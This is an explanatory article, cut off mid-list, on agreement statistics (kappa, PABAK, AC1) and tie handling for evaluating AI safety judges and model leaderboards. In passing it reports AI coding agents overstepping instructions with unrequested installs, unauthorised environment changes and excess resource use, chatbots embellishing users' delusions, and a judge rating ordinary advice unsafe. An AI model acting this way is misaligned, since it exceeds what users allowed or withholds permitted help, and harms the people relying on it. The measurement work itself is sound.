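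PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if both labels were equally common. The formula then reduces to 2P_o − 1, so PABAK is raw agreement (P_o) on a different scale.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases labelled "unsafe", averaged over the two raters. When one label dominates, this falls towards 0, whereas kappa's chance agreement, P_e, rises towards 1. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objected to kappa on the grounds that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

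Suppose people label 1,000 responses and find 30 unsafe. The table compares five possible judges. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that a judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Unsafe responses caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always says "safe") | 0 | 97.0% | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.969 | 0% | undefined |
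| 15 | 15 | 97.0% | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.968 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 30 | 97.0% | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.967 | 100% | 50% |
| 27 | 50 | 94.7% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.941 | 90% | 35% |
| 0 | 30 | 94.0% | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.936 | 0% | 0% |

The first three judges have the same agreement and the same PABAK, although one catches none of the unsafe cases and another catches all of them. AC1 rounds to 0.97 for all three, and the third decimal ranks them in the wrong order. The last judge has an AC1 of 0.94 even though all its flags are wrong.

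Kappa differs among the first three judges, but it doesn't show whether a judge's errors are missed cases or false alarms. The second and fourth judges both have a kappa of 0.48, yet one misses half of the unsafe responses and the other misses a tenth, a difference that only recall shows directly.

Recall is also uncertain when there are few unsafe cases. If a judge catches 15 of 30 unsafe responses, the 95% interval on its recall runs from about 33% to 67%, even though 1,000 responses were labelled. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way would take about 100 unsafe responses, which means labelling more than 3,000 responses at this prevalence.

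### High agreement, low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases in 1990 where raters agree on most items but have a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give examples in which two raters agree on 85 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.70 when both labels are about equally common, but 0.32 when 80 of the agreed items have one label and 5 have the other.

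One reading is that kappa is at fault. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the estimates as biased under these conditions and favour AC1. It is true that kappa can change when the judge doesn't. Consider a judge that always catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones:

| Share of responses that are unsafe | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Precision |
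|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 67% |
| 3% | 94.9% | 0.49 | 0.94 | 36% |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 15% |

A fixed pass mark for kappa is therefore stricter on datasets with fewer unsafe cases. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) requires an average kappa of 0.6 among three AI judges on 200 items. By that standard, the judge in the table would pass at 10% prevalence and fail at 3%. The paper uses the mark only to test consistency, because agreement cannot show which labels are correct.

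A low kappa can also be read as a sign of a real weakness that raw agreement hides. Precision in the table falls along with kappa, and at 1% prevalence, 85% of the judge's flags would be false. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI readings of chest X-rays, similarly objects that PABAK removes the effects of prevalence, which are informative, and implies that half of all patients have each condition.

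Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative items separately. Agreement on unsafe items is

2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Agreement on unsafe items is the same as the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. For the judge that caught 15 of 30 unsafe responses with 15 false alarms, F1 is 0.50, while agreement on safe items is 0.98. These two figures explain most of the paradox. The 97% overall agreement mostly reflects safe responses, while the kappa of 0.48 is close to the agreement on unsafe ones. As unsafe cases become rarer, kappa and F1 converge.

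The second reading is more useful to someone checking a safety judge on one dataset, because the judge's job is to find the rare cases. The first is a good reason not to compare kappas across datasets. If a dataset contains only one kind of item, no agreement statistic can show whether judges would recognise the other kind. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a panel of AI judges sorted requests about malicious software into those asking for code and those asking for knowledge. The consensus was "code" for all 953 requests from three benchmarks (MalwareBench, RedCode and RMCBench) and for 1,993 of the 1,995 from a fourth, ASTRA. Average agreement on the four benchmarks ranged from 85% to 99%, but kappa was uninformative. AC1 would be high, but it couldn't show whether the judges would recognise a request for knowledge.

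Some researchers report several statistics together. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, and omits kappa where every item has the same label. Kappa's verbal grades, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, should not be applied to AC1, because the two scales are not comparable, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. In the comparison of kappa and AC1 on personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement on the same labels would have been graded "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

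### What a negative kappa means

Rarity can pull kappa towards zero, but it can't push it below zero. The numerator of kappa can be rewritten as

P_o − P_e = 2p(1 − p)(recall − false-alarm rate)

where p is the share of items that people labelled unsafe and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that the judge flags. Prevalence affects only the size of this quantity. Its sign is negative only if the judge flags safe items at a higher rate than unsafe ones. When both labels of interest are rare, this usually means that the judge and the humans flagged different items. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics page from the University of York, likewise interprets a kappa below zero as positive disagreement.

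*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI coding agents overstep their instructions, for example by installing packages nobody asked for. Three annotators labelled 200 agent runs, and their majority labels were compared with those of three AI judges. On whether an agent had read the right files, Gemini-3-Flash had 96.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.85. On unauthorised changes to the computing environment and excessive use of resources, its agreement was above 92%, but its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02. Do and colleagues cite the kappa paradox, attributing the negative kappas mostly to the rarity of violations, and used Gemini-3-Flash as the benchmark's judge.

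The published figures are precise enough to reconstruct what happened. If the agreement rates and the kappas cover the same 200 runs, only these counts fit:

| Violation | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Human-flagged runs caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 14 |
| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 3 |
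| Environment | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 51 |
| Resources | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| Resources | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Resources | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

Gemini-3-Flash missed all four violations that people found, and it flagged 24 cases that people did not. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with people more often, at 99.5% and 98.5%. Four violations are too few to measure recall, since the 95% interval on 0 out of 4 extends to about 60%. But all 24 flags were wrong, which suggests that precision is below about 14%.

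The judge and the annotators may also have applied different standards. Do and colleagues told the annotators to label ambiguous cases of resource use as no violation, and the judge's prompt has no such rule. Disagreements also clustered in runs with very long logs. In the 200 labelled runs, the judge reported environment violations in 7% and the annotators reported them in 0.5%. Whatever the cause, the check gives little support to the judge's violation rates on the full benchmark, which reach 53% for environment changes by one agent.

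The opposite imbalance occurs when nearly every response fails. *ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three AI judges to confirm that adversarial prompts had made a weak model fail. Each judge marked 90% to 97% of responses as failures. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but their kappas ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. Khandelwal attributes the negative kappas to skewed labels and does not treat them as proof that the judges are independent. The percentages are consistent with 30 responses and seven passes in total, with no response passed by more than one judge. But two judges who each passed three of 30 responses at random would overlap on only 0.3 responses on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence. The test needed more responses that deserved to pass.

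### Judges that agree with one another

A judge can be consistent and still fail to recognise unsafe responses. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested six AI judges without human labels in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). The judges assessed responses to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. The researchers also translated each response into five languages to see whether the verdicts changed.

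On the advice and decision requests, GPT-4o-Mini, which had also written the responses, gave the same safety verdict every time in all six languages. Its self-agreement was 100%, but Krippendorff's alpha was undefined because the verdicts never varied. Command-A had 98.7% self-agreement and an alpha of 0.09, while Gemini-2.5-Flash had only 87.3% self-agreement but an alpha of 0.46.

Agreement among the six judges on whether the English responses were safe was 92% for violence and similar subjects, with an alpha of 0.60, and 74% for advice and decisions, with an alpha of −0.04. If the 74% is an average over pairs of judges, it and the alpha imply that about 15% of verdicts on advice and decisions were "unsafe", close to the one-sixth of verdicts that each judge contributed. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that an AI system should not give such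 advice. The low alpha therefore reflects a real difference in standards as well as skewed labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together, but without human labels neither measure shows whether Haiku or the other five judges were right.

### One kappa for several criteria

Studies that use several safety criteria often pool them into one kappa, which can make a judge look better than it is on any single criterion. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of responses on half of the criteria and for 10% on the other half. A judge that ignored the responses and always gave each criterion's usual answer would have a kappa of 0 on every criterion. But across all the criteria pooled together, it would agree with the correct answers 90% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.80.

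In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses, such as whether the response validated a delusion, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Across the 448 answers, kappa between the AI judges and this consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for a majority vote of the three. The researchers preferred kappa to F1 because they expected most answers to be "no".

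The results for individual criteria are more informative. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response embellished a delusion. Embellishment can be dangerous, as when a chatbot advised building a protective barrier to a user who believed that hostile forces wanted to steal their powers. A developer who wanted to catch such replies would need to know the judge's recall on that criterion, but 64 responses to 16 prompts may contain few examples. The human raters also had no clinical training, so even perfect agreement with them would not make the judge a substitute for a clinician.

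### Whether a high kappa protects later conclusions

Developers usually also use a judge's labels to compare models or track changes over time, and a judge that agrees well with people overall can still get these comparisons wrong. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this on 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. In the crowdworkers' labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread, while in Claude Haiku 5.5's labels it rises by 0.93 points.

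The difference comes mainly from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word or its variants and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku's false alarms increase with depth. In a 5% sample of the data, replacing "you" with third-person words removed about two-thirds of the false rise.

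Haiku's overall agreement was poor in any case. In that sample, it caught 65% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. Because only 7.5% of comments were toxic, only about 22% of its flags were correct, and its kappa was 0.24. Its agreement was about 80% and its AC1 was 0.73. A judge that called nothing toxic would have scored higher on both, with 92.5% agreement and an AC1 of 0.92.

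A higher kappa would have helped, but it offers no guarantee. Yue and Vance prove that a judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where it makes its few errors. In practice, judges and classifiers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a trend or created a significant one that was absent from the human labels, though they sometimes missed one that was present. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing among language models. When seven of them flagged as many comments as the crowd, the two with the highest kappas distorted the trend most.

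The same problem can affect a comparison of two chatbots. Suppose 3% of each chatbot's replies are unsafe and a judge catches half of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1.5% of the first chatbot's safe replies and 4% of the second's, perhaps because of their style, it will flag 3.0% of the first chatbot's replies and 5.4% of the second's. A developer would wrongly conclude that the second chatbot is much less safe.

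### How common unsafe labels are

The share of harmful items varies widely between datasets that researchers use to test safety judges. Yue and Vance report these shares, from which we can calculate the agreement of a judge that never flags anything:

| Dataset | Human label | Share with the label | Agreement if the judge never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (news comments) | toxic | 7.6% | 92.4% |
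| CGA-Wiki (Wikipedia talk pages) | personal attack | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| CAD (Reddit threads) | abuse | 16.2% | 83.8% |
| Qian and colleagues' Reddit data | hate speech | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| BAD (dialogues with chatbots) | unsafe turn | 39.2% | 60.8% |
| Qian and colleagues' Gab data | hate speech | 43.3% | 56.7% |

These shares depend partly on how people built the datasets, and none of them measures how often a deployed chatbot gives unsafe replies. The Reddit and Gab conversations with hate speech labels came from keyword searches, and CGA-Wiki was built so that half of its conversations end in an attack. Agreement of 85% would be excellent on Gab, but on Civil Comments a judge could beat it by giving every comment the most common label.

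Graded ratings may not solve the problem. Civil Comments raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", but for about two-thirds of comments, no rater chose either toxic option. If a researcher ranked comments by their share of toxic votes, at least 45% of pairs would tie at zero, a ceiling effect at the harmless end of the scale. A middle grade can also mean different things to different judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their AI judges to rate requests as safe, unsafe or "dual-use", meaning potentially harmful or harmless. On the advice and decision requests, Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% safe, while Gemma-3-27B rated only 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use.

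### Labelling more unsafe cases and reweighting

The most efficient way to measure recall is to label a sample that includes extra unsafe cases, then weight the results to match real use. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases when planning a study of rater agreement. The results need weighting because a balanced sample has a larger share of unsafe cases than real use does.

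Suppose a developer has 100,000 logged responses, of which 3,000 are unsafe. The judge flags 3,000 responses, and half of those are unsafe, so its true recall is 50%. The developer labels 500 flagged responses and finds 250 unsafe, then labels 500 unflagged ones and finds 8 unsafe. In this sample the judge caught 250 of 258 unsafe responses, an apparent recall of 97%. But each labeled response represents 6 responses if it was flagged and 194 if it wasn't. Weighting the counts accordingly gives an estimated 1,500 unsafe responses caught and 1,552 missed, for a recall of 49%.

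This design measures precision well but recall poorly. The estimate of missed cases depends on just 8 responses, and the interval on recall is still about 33% to 66%, the same as for a random sample of 1,000. To narrow that interval, the developer has to find more of the unsafe responses that the judge missed, using a signal other than the judge's verdict. A second classifier, user complaints or a keyword search might work. Suppose a second classifier marks 4,850 of the unflagged responses as suspicious, including most of the missed cases.

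| Group | Responses | Labelled | Unsafe in sample | Weight per label | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 3,000 | 200 | 100 | 15 | 1,500 |
| Marked only by the second classifier | 4,850 | 300 | 83 | 16.2 | 1,342 |
| Neither | 92,150 | 500 | 1 | 184.3 | 184 |

The estimated recall is 1,500 / 3,026, or 50%, again from 1,000 labels. The largest uncertainty is in the last group, where the one unsafe response found represents an estimated 184. The true number there could be anywhere from a few to about 1,000, which alone would put recall between 39% and 53%. Sampling error in the other groups widens the range somewhat, but it is still narrower than before. Skipping the last group would save 500 labels but leave no way to find unsafe responses that both the judge and the second classifier miss.

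Yue and Vance use a more elaborate version of this method. They use a statistical model to choose comments for people to label, favouring those that most affect the trend and are hardest to predict. They then weight each label's correction to the model by one over the comment's chance of selection. They spread at least a tenth of each main round of labelling evenly over all comments, so none has a negligible chance of selection. In simulations, the intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

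Weighting requires known selection probabilities, which a developer won't have if the extra unsafe cases come from elsewhere, such as a set of deliberately hostile prompts. In that case the developer can measure recall, r, and the false-alarm rate, f, separately, and calculate precision for the real prevalence, p:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones (f = 0.05), its precision is 95% in a balanced test but 36% when 3% of responses are unsafe. This assumes the judge does as well on ordinary unsafe responses as on the hostile set, but ordinary ones may be subtler.

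Correcting a comparison with a single pair of error rates is also risky. The standard correction for a trend divides the trend by recall minus the false-alarm rate. When Yue and Vance applied it to Haiku's labels, the false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because the formula assumes errors are equally common at every depth. A developer who plans to compare two chatbots should therefore label enough responses from each to measure the judge's recall and false-alarm rate for each chatbot separately.

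## Handling ties in pairwise preferences and model rankings

When people compare two answers, they often say neither is better. A researcher can keep these ties as a third label or discard them, and the choice changes both a judge's measured agreement with people and the distances between models on a leaderboard. The best-known result about AI judges, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, excludes ties. With ties included, the figure is about 66%.

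### Where the 80% figure comes from

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chatbots answer the questions and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. The researchers also used about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. They calculated the AI judges' agreement with people twice, once with three possible verdicts (first better, second better, tie) and once using only comparisons that neither the AI judge nor the person called a tie.

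| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties removed | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |
| GPT-4 and people, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% | 864 of 1,325 |
| Two people, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% | 474 of 707 |
| GPT-4 and people, Arena | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
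| GPT-3.5 and people, Arena | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude and people, Arena | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

Random guessing would score 33% with ties included and 50% without them. The paper's abstract reports over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans. Agreement exceeds 80% only when ties are removed, but with or without ties, GPT-4 matched people about as often as they matched one another.

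Removing ties discards about a third of the MT-Bench comparisons, and agreement on those is poor. On the first turn, GPT-4 and the human rater agreed on 66% of all 1,343 comparisons (about 886) and on 85% of the 859 in which neither called a tie (about 730). In the other 484, where at least one of them called a tie, they agreed about 156 times, or roughly one time in three.

The Arena rows show that removing ties can make a judge look better than it is if it often doesn't pick a winner. Without ties, the three judges are within four points of one another, but only about half of the comparisons remain for GPT-3.5 and Claude, versus 63% for GPT-4. With ties included, GPT-4 leads by ten points or more.

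Ties from people and from the judges also had different causes. Zheng and colleagues asked people to use the tie button sparingly. They showed each judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. Such a tie reflects position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second, and is weak evidence that the answers are equally good. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24%.

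The comparisons left after removing ties are probably also easier. Among them, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The 85% figure is still useful for estimating how often GPT-4 picks the wrong winner, if it is reported with the share of comparisons it covers.

### Exact match and kappa on different comparisons

A more recent study seems to show that correcting for chance removes much of this agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, including 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa (chance-corrected agreement) on MT-Bench, but it was only 0.511, compared with an exact match of 0.849 with the human labels. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than exact match. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa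 deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

If both figures described the same comparisons, the kappa formula would give the chance agreement directly:

P_e = (P_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

A chance agreement of 0.69 is implausibly high. Chance agreement is 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two. To reach 0.69 with two labels, the judge and the people would each have had to prefer, say, the first answer 81% of the time.

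The paper's definitions suggest an explanation. Exact match leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, because Norman and colleagues describe three balanced labels with a chance level of about one third. If so, a kappa of 0.511 means that Gemini agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons (0.33 + 0.511 × 0.67 = 0.67), close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

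About half of Gemini's 34-point gap would then come from putting the ties back (0.85 to 0.67), and the other half from correcting for chance (0.67 to 0.51). An exact match of 0.849 on a balanced three-way set would give a kappa of 0.77. The paper's rule of thumb, that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, therefore applies only when the 85% excludes ties.

Exact match may also leave out the judge's own ties. In JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks, each pair has one objectively correct answer, so chance agreement should be about 0.5 if the correct answer comes first half the time. Gemini's figures, 0.964 and 0.841, imply chance agreement of 0.77. Both figures would make sense if Gemini called about 5% of pairs ties and exact match skipped them.

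Because the two measures cover different comparisons, a judge's handling of ties can change its rank. Claude Sonnet 4 had an exact match of 0.843 on MT-Bench, sixth among the 21 judges and less than a point behind Gemini. By kappa it was thirteenth, with 0.440. It seems either to miss ties or to call too many, and a table of its three verdicts against the human ones would show which. Reporting kappa beside exact match is sound advice, but both need to cover the same comparisons.

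### Three ways to rank models when votes are tied

Leaderboards turn pairwise votes into one rating per model, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena, the operator of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, also uses in its published ranking code. Each model has a strength, and if two models have strengths a and b, the probability that the first wins is

P(A wins) = a / (a + b)

Ratings usually appear on the Elo scale from chess, where the gap between two models is 400 × log₁₀(a/b) and a/b is the odds that the first beats the second. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula doesn't account for ties, so a researcher has to drop them, count each one as half a win for both models, or add ties as an outcome in the statistical model.

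*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses two of these options side by side. For its Bradley–Terry ranking, it adds half of a pair's ties to each model's wins. For its other ranking, it uses a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, in which a tie has its own probability:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. If ν is zero, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper had suggested a different model in 1967. In theirs, a voter declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, which the parameter θ represents:

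P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

With θ = 1 there are no ties, and this also reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose model A wins 30 votes against model B, loses 10 and ties 60.

| Method | Strength ratio a/b | Elo gap | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 30 / 10 = 3 | 191 | none |
| Count half wins | (30 + 30) / (10 + 30) = 1.5 | 70 | none |
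| Rao–Kupper | 1.96 | 117 | θ = 4.58 |
| Davidson | 3 | 191 | ν = 3.46 |

The Davidson ratio is the number of wins divided by the number of losses, and ν is 60 / √(30 × 10). Setting a = 3 and b = 1 gives a denominator of 3 + 1 + 6 = 10, so Davidson predicts 30% wins, 10% losses and 60% ties. Rao–Kupper predicts exactly the same percentages. We therefore can't tell from the votes which method is right, even though Davidson puts the models 191 points apart and Rao–Kupper 117.

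A gap of 191 points means that A wins three-quarters of the votes in which people have a preference. A gap of 70 means that A earns 60% of the available points if a tie is worth half a point. Someone deciding whether to pay more for A would probably find the raw counts more helpful than either gap, because they show that switching from B to A visibly improves the answers to only 30 questions in 100 and makes the answers to 10 worse.

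Davidson's model keeps the 191-point gap only if ν is estimated from this pair alone, but a ranking of many models normally uses one ν for all pairs. Suppose model C has 75 wins, 25 losses and no ties against model D. C also wins three-quarters of its decisive votes, so with separate tie parameters both gaps are 191 points. With a shared ν, the best fit puts A and B 107 points apart and C and D 292 points apart. The shared ν predicts some ties in every pair, and more when the two models are close, so an unusually large number of ties shrinks the estimated gap and an unusually small number widens it.

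The choice of how to handle ties can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that against the same opponent, model X has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, and model Y has 65 wins and 35 losses. Dropping ties puts X 191 points ahead of the opponent and Y 108 points ahead. Counting each tie as half a win reduces X's lead to 70 points and leaves Y's at 108. Davidson's model with a shared ν also ranks Y first, because each model's estimated lead over the opponent then depends only on its wins plus half its ties.

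The way ties are counted may hardly change the order of models on a large leaderboard. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) calculated ratings from Chatbot Arena votes twice, first counting ties as half wins and then leaving them out, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.999. If all pairs tie about equally often, counting ties as half wins shrinks every rating gap in a similar way, so the correlation stays almost intact. The size of the gaps can still differ a lot. In these data, about 64% of votes were decisive, and the stronger model won about two-thirds of them. For a pair with those rates, the gap is about 120 points without ties and 75 if the remaining votes count as half wins.

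Two models can also tie on the leaderboard, which is different from tying in individual votes. Arena reports a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst rank it could hold, given the uncertainty in the ratings. Two models' spreads can overlap because the models have few votes, even if people almost never called their answers equal.

### What a draw means in arena votes

Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that two models are equally good. In an Elo system, each vote changes a model's rating by K × (result − expected result), where K sets the size of the step. Draws therefore pull unequal ratings together. If one model is 191 points ahead, its expected result is 0.75, so a draw lowers its rating by a quarter of K and raises its opponent's by the same amount.

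In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that draws reflect the question more than the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will give the same answer. They tested this on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models with web search and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

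They went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result (win, loss or draw) from the current ratings before updating them. Then they repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, though they still tested predictions on draws. Average accuracy rose by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and less for two other rating systems. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not produce this improvement, so it did not come from using less data. They had tuned the tie threshold for predictions with draw updates included, which, if anything, favoured the standard method of updating after draws.

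The gains are small in absolute terms. On the web search votes, for instance, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But draws make up about a third of the data, and ignoring all of them still made the ratings' predictions slightly more accurate.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity to see what draws depend on. Draws were 37% more likely on questions graded 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those graded 0 for subjectivity. Most other grades made no clear difference. The gap between the two models' ratings also had little effect, with draws slightly rarer only among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps.

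That last result is weaker evidence against the usual tie models than it seems. If equally strong models draw 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts a draw rate of 34% for a rating gap of 100 points and 32% for a gap of 200. Under Davidson's model, then, draws are almost as common between moderately unequal models as between equal ones, which is roughly what Tang and colleagues found. Their result does contradict the stronger claim that a draw on one question shows that the two models are equally good.

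In the 30–10–60 example, the 60 ties might all come from questions so easy that both models answer them perfectly, while A wins 30 of the 40 harder ones. Replacing the easy questions with hard ones would then raise the half-win gap from 70 to about 191 points without any change in either model. If most users ask easy questions, the 70-point gap describes their experience better, but the 191-point gap is more relevant to someone who asks hard ones.

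### "Both are bad" is a separate verdict

Chatbot Arena has had two buttons for votes without a winner since April 2023, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues found that people chose a tie in 18.7% of votes and "both are bad" in 17.0%. Researchers sometimes merge the two, as Zheng and colleagues did when they trained a small judge on Arena votes. Tang and colleagues' data also seem to combine them, judging by the share of draws they report.

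"Tie" and "both are bad" votes follow different trends over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change either. The increase in "both are bad" votes remained after the researchers controlled for the type of question and compared votes by the same person, so they conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better models.

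This change in standards would shift the ratings on a leaderboard that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the drop that Chen and colleagues estimate for the first seven months of 2024. The rating gap would shrink from 83 to 66 points, and the weaker model would seem to be catching up. If the leaderboard excluded ties, the gap would stay at 120 points.

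Merging the labels also removes information useful for checking an AI judge. Calling two excellent answers a tie is a different judgment from calling two useless answers a tie, and only separate labels can show whether people would agree with each one.

### Questions with several correct answers

RewardBench 2, a test for reward models (models that score answers, often to train other models), deliberately includes questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores. The test therefore also compares the spread among the correct answers' scores with the gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers.

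Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers 8.1, 7.9 and 7.6 and a wrong one 5.0. The correct answers are spread over 0.5 points, and the lowest is 2.6 above the wrong answer, so the model passes. Another model gives the correct answers 9.0, 6.0 and 5.5 and the wrong one 5.0. It also ranks every correct answer above the wrong one, but the 3.5-point gap between its highest- and lowest-scored correct colours is seven times the 0.5-point margin between right and wrong. Comparing only correct answers with wrong ones would not reveal this difference between the models. This approach doesn't need a fixed tie threshold, since each question supplies its own, but it works only where people can list the correct answers.

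### When a tie hides a real difference

A common way to correct a biased judge is to tell it what to ignore, but this can produce more ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built TraceJudgeBench in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* to test whether these extra ties are correct. It covers one bias, a preference for answers that display sources. Systems that look up documents before answering often attach source titles, citation markers and quoted passages, and a judge may reward these even when they add nothing.

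The benchmark contains three kinds of pairs in which both answers are correct, so a tie could be right or wrong depending on the pair. Two people checked each set of natural or graded pairs without knowing which answer was supposed to be better.

- In equivalent pairs, one answer is a copy of the other with citations added. The right verdict is a tie.
- In borderline pairs, the plain answer explains its reasoning a little more specifically. Both people preferred it in only 1 pair out of 100, and in 96 at least one of them chose a tie.
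- In pairs with a moderate gap, the answer with citations leaves out a necessary step. Both people preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs out of 100 and called the other nine ties.

One question in the last group asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and include evidence about the Mascogos, a community there. Only the plain answer includes the evidence connecting the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

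The bias was large with a plain prompt. GPT-5.5 preferred the copy with citations in 86% of equivalent pairs made from HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47%. With a strict prompt, all three called every such pair a tie. A developer who tested the strict prompt only on equivalent pairs would have concluded that it worked perfectly.

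Zhao and colleagues then tried five prompts of increasing strictness on the pairs with a moderate gap:

1. The plain prompt asks for the better answer overall.
2. The warning adds that an answer isn't better merely because it looks well sourced.
3. The third prompt tells the judge to ignore citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information.
4. The fourth puts correctness first, but allows the judge to use completeness of support as a tiebreaker.
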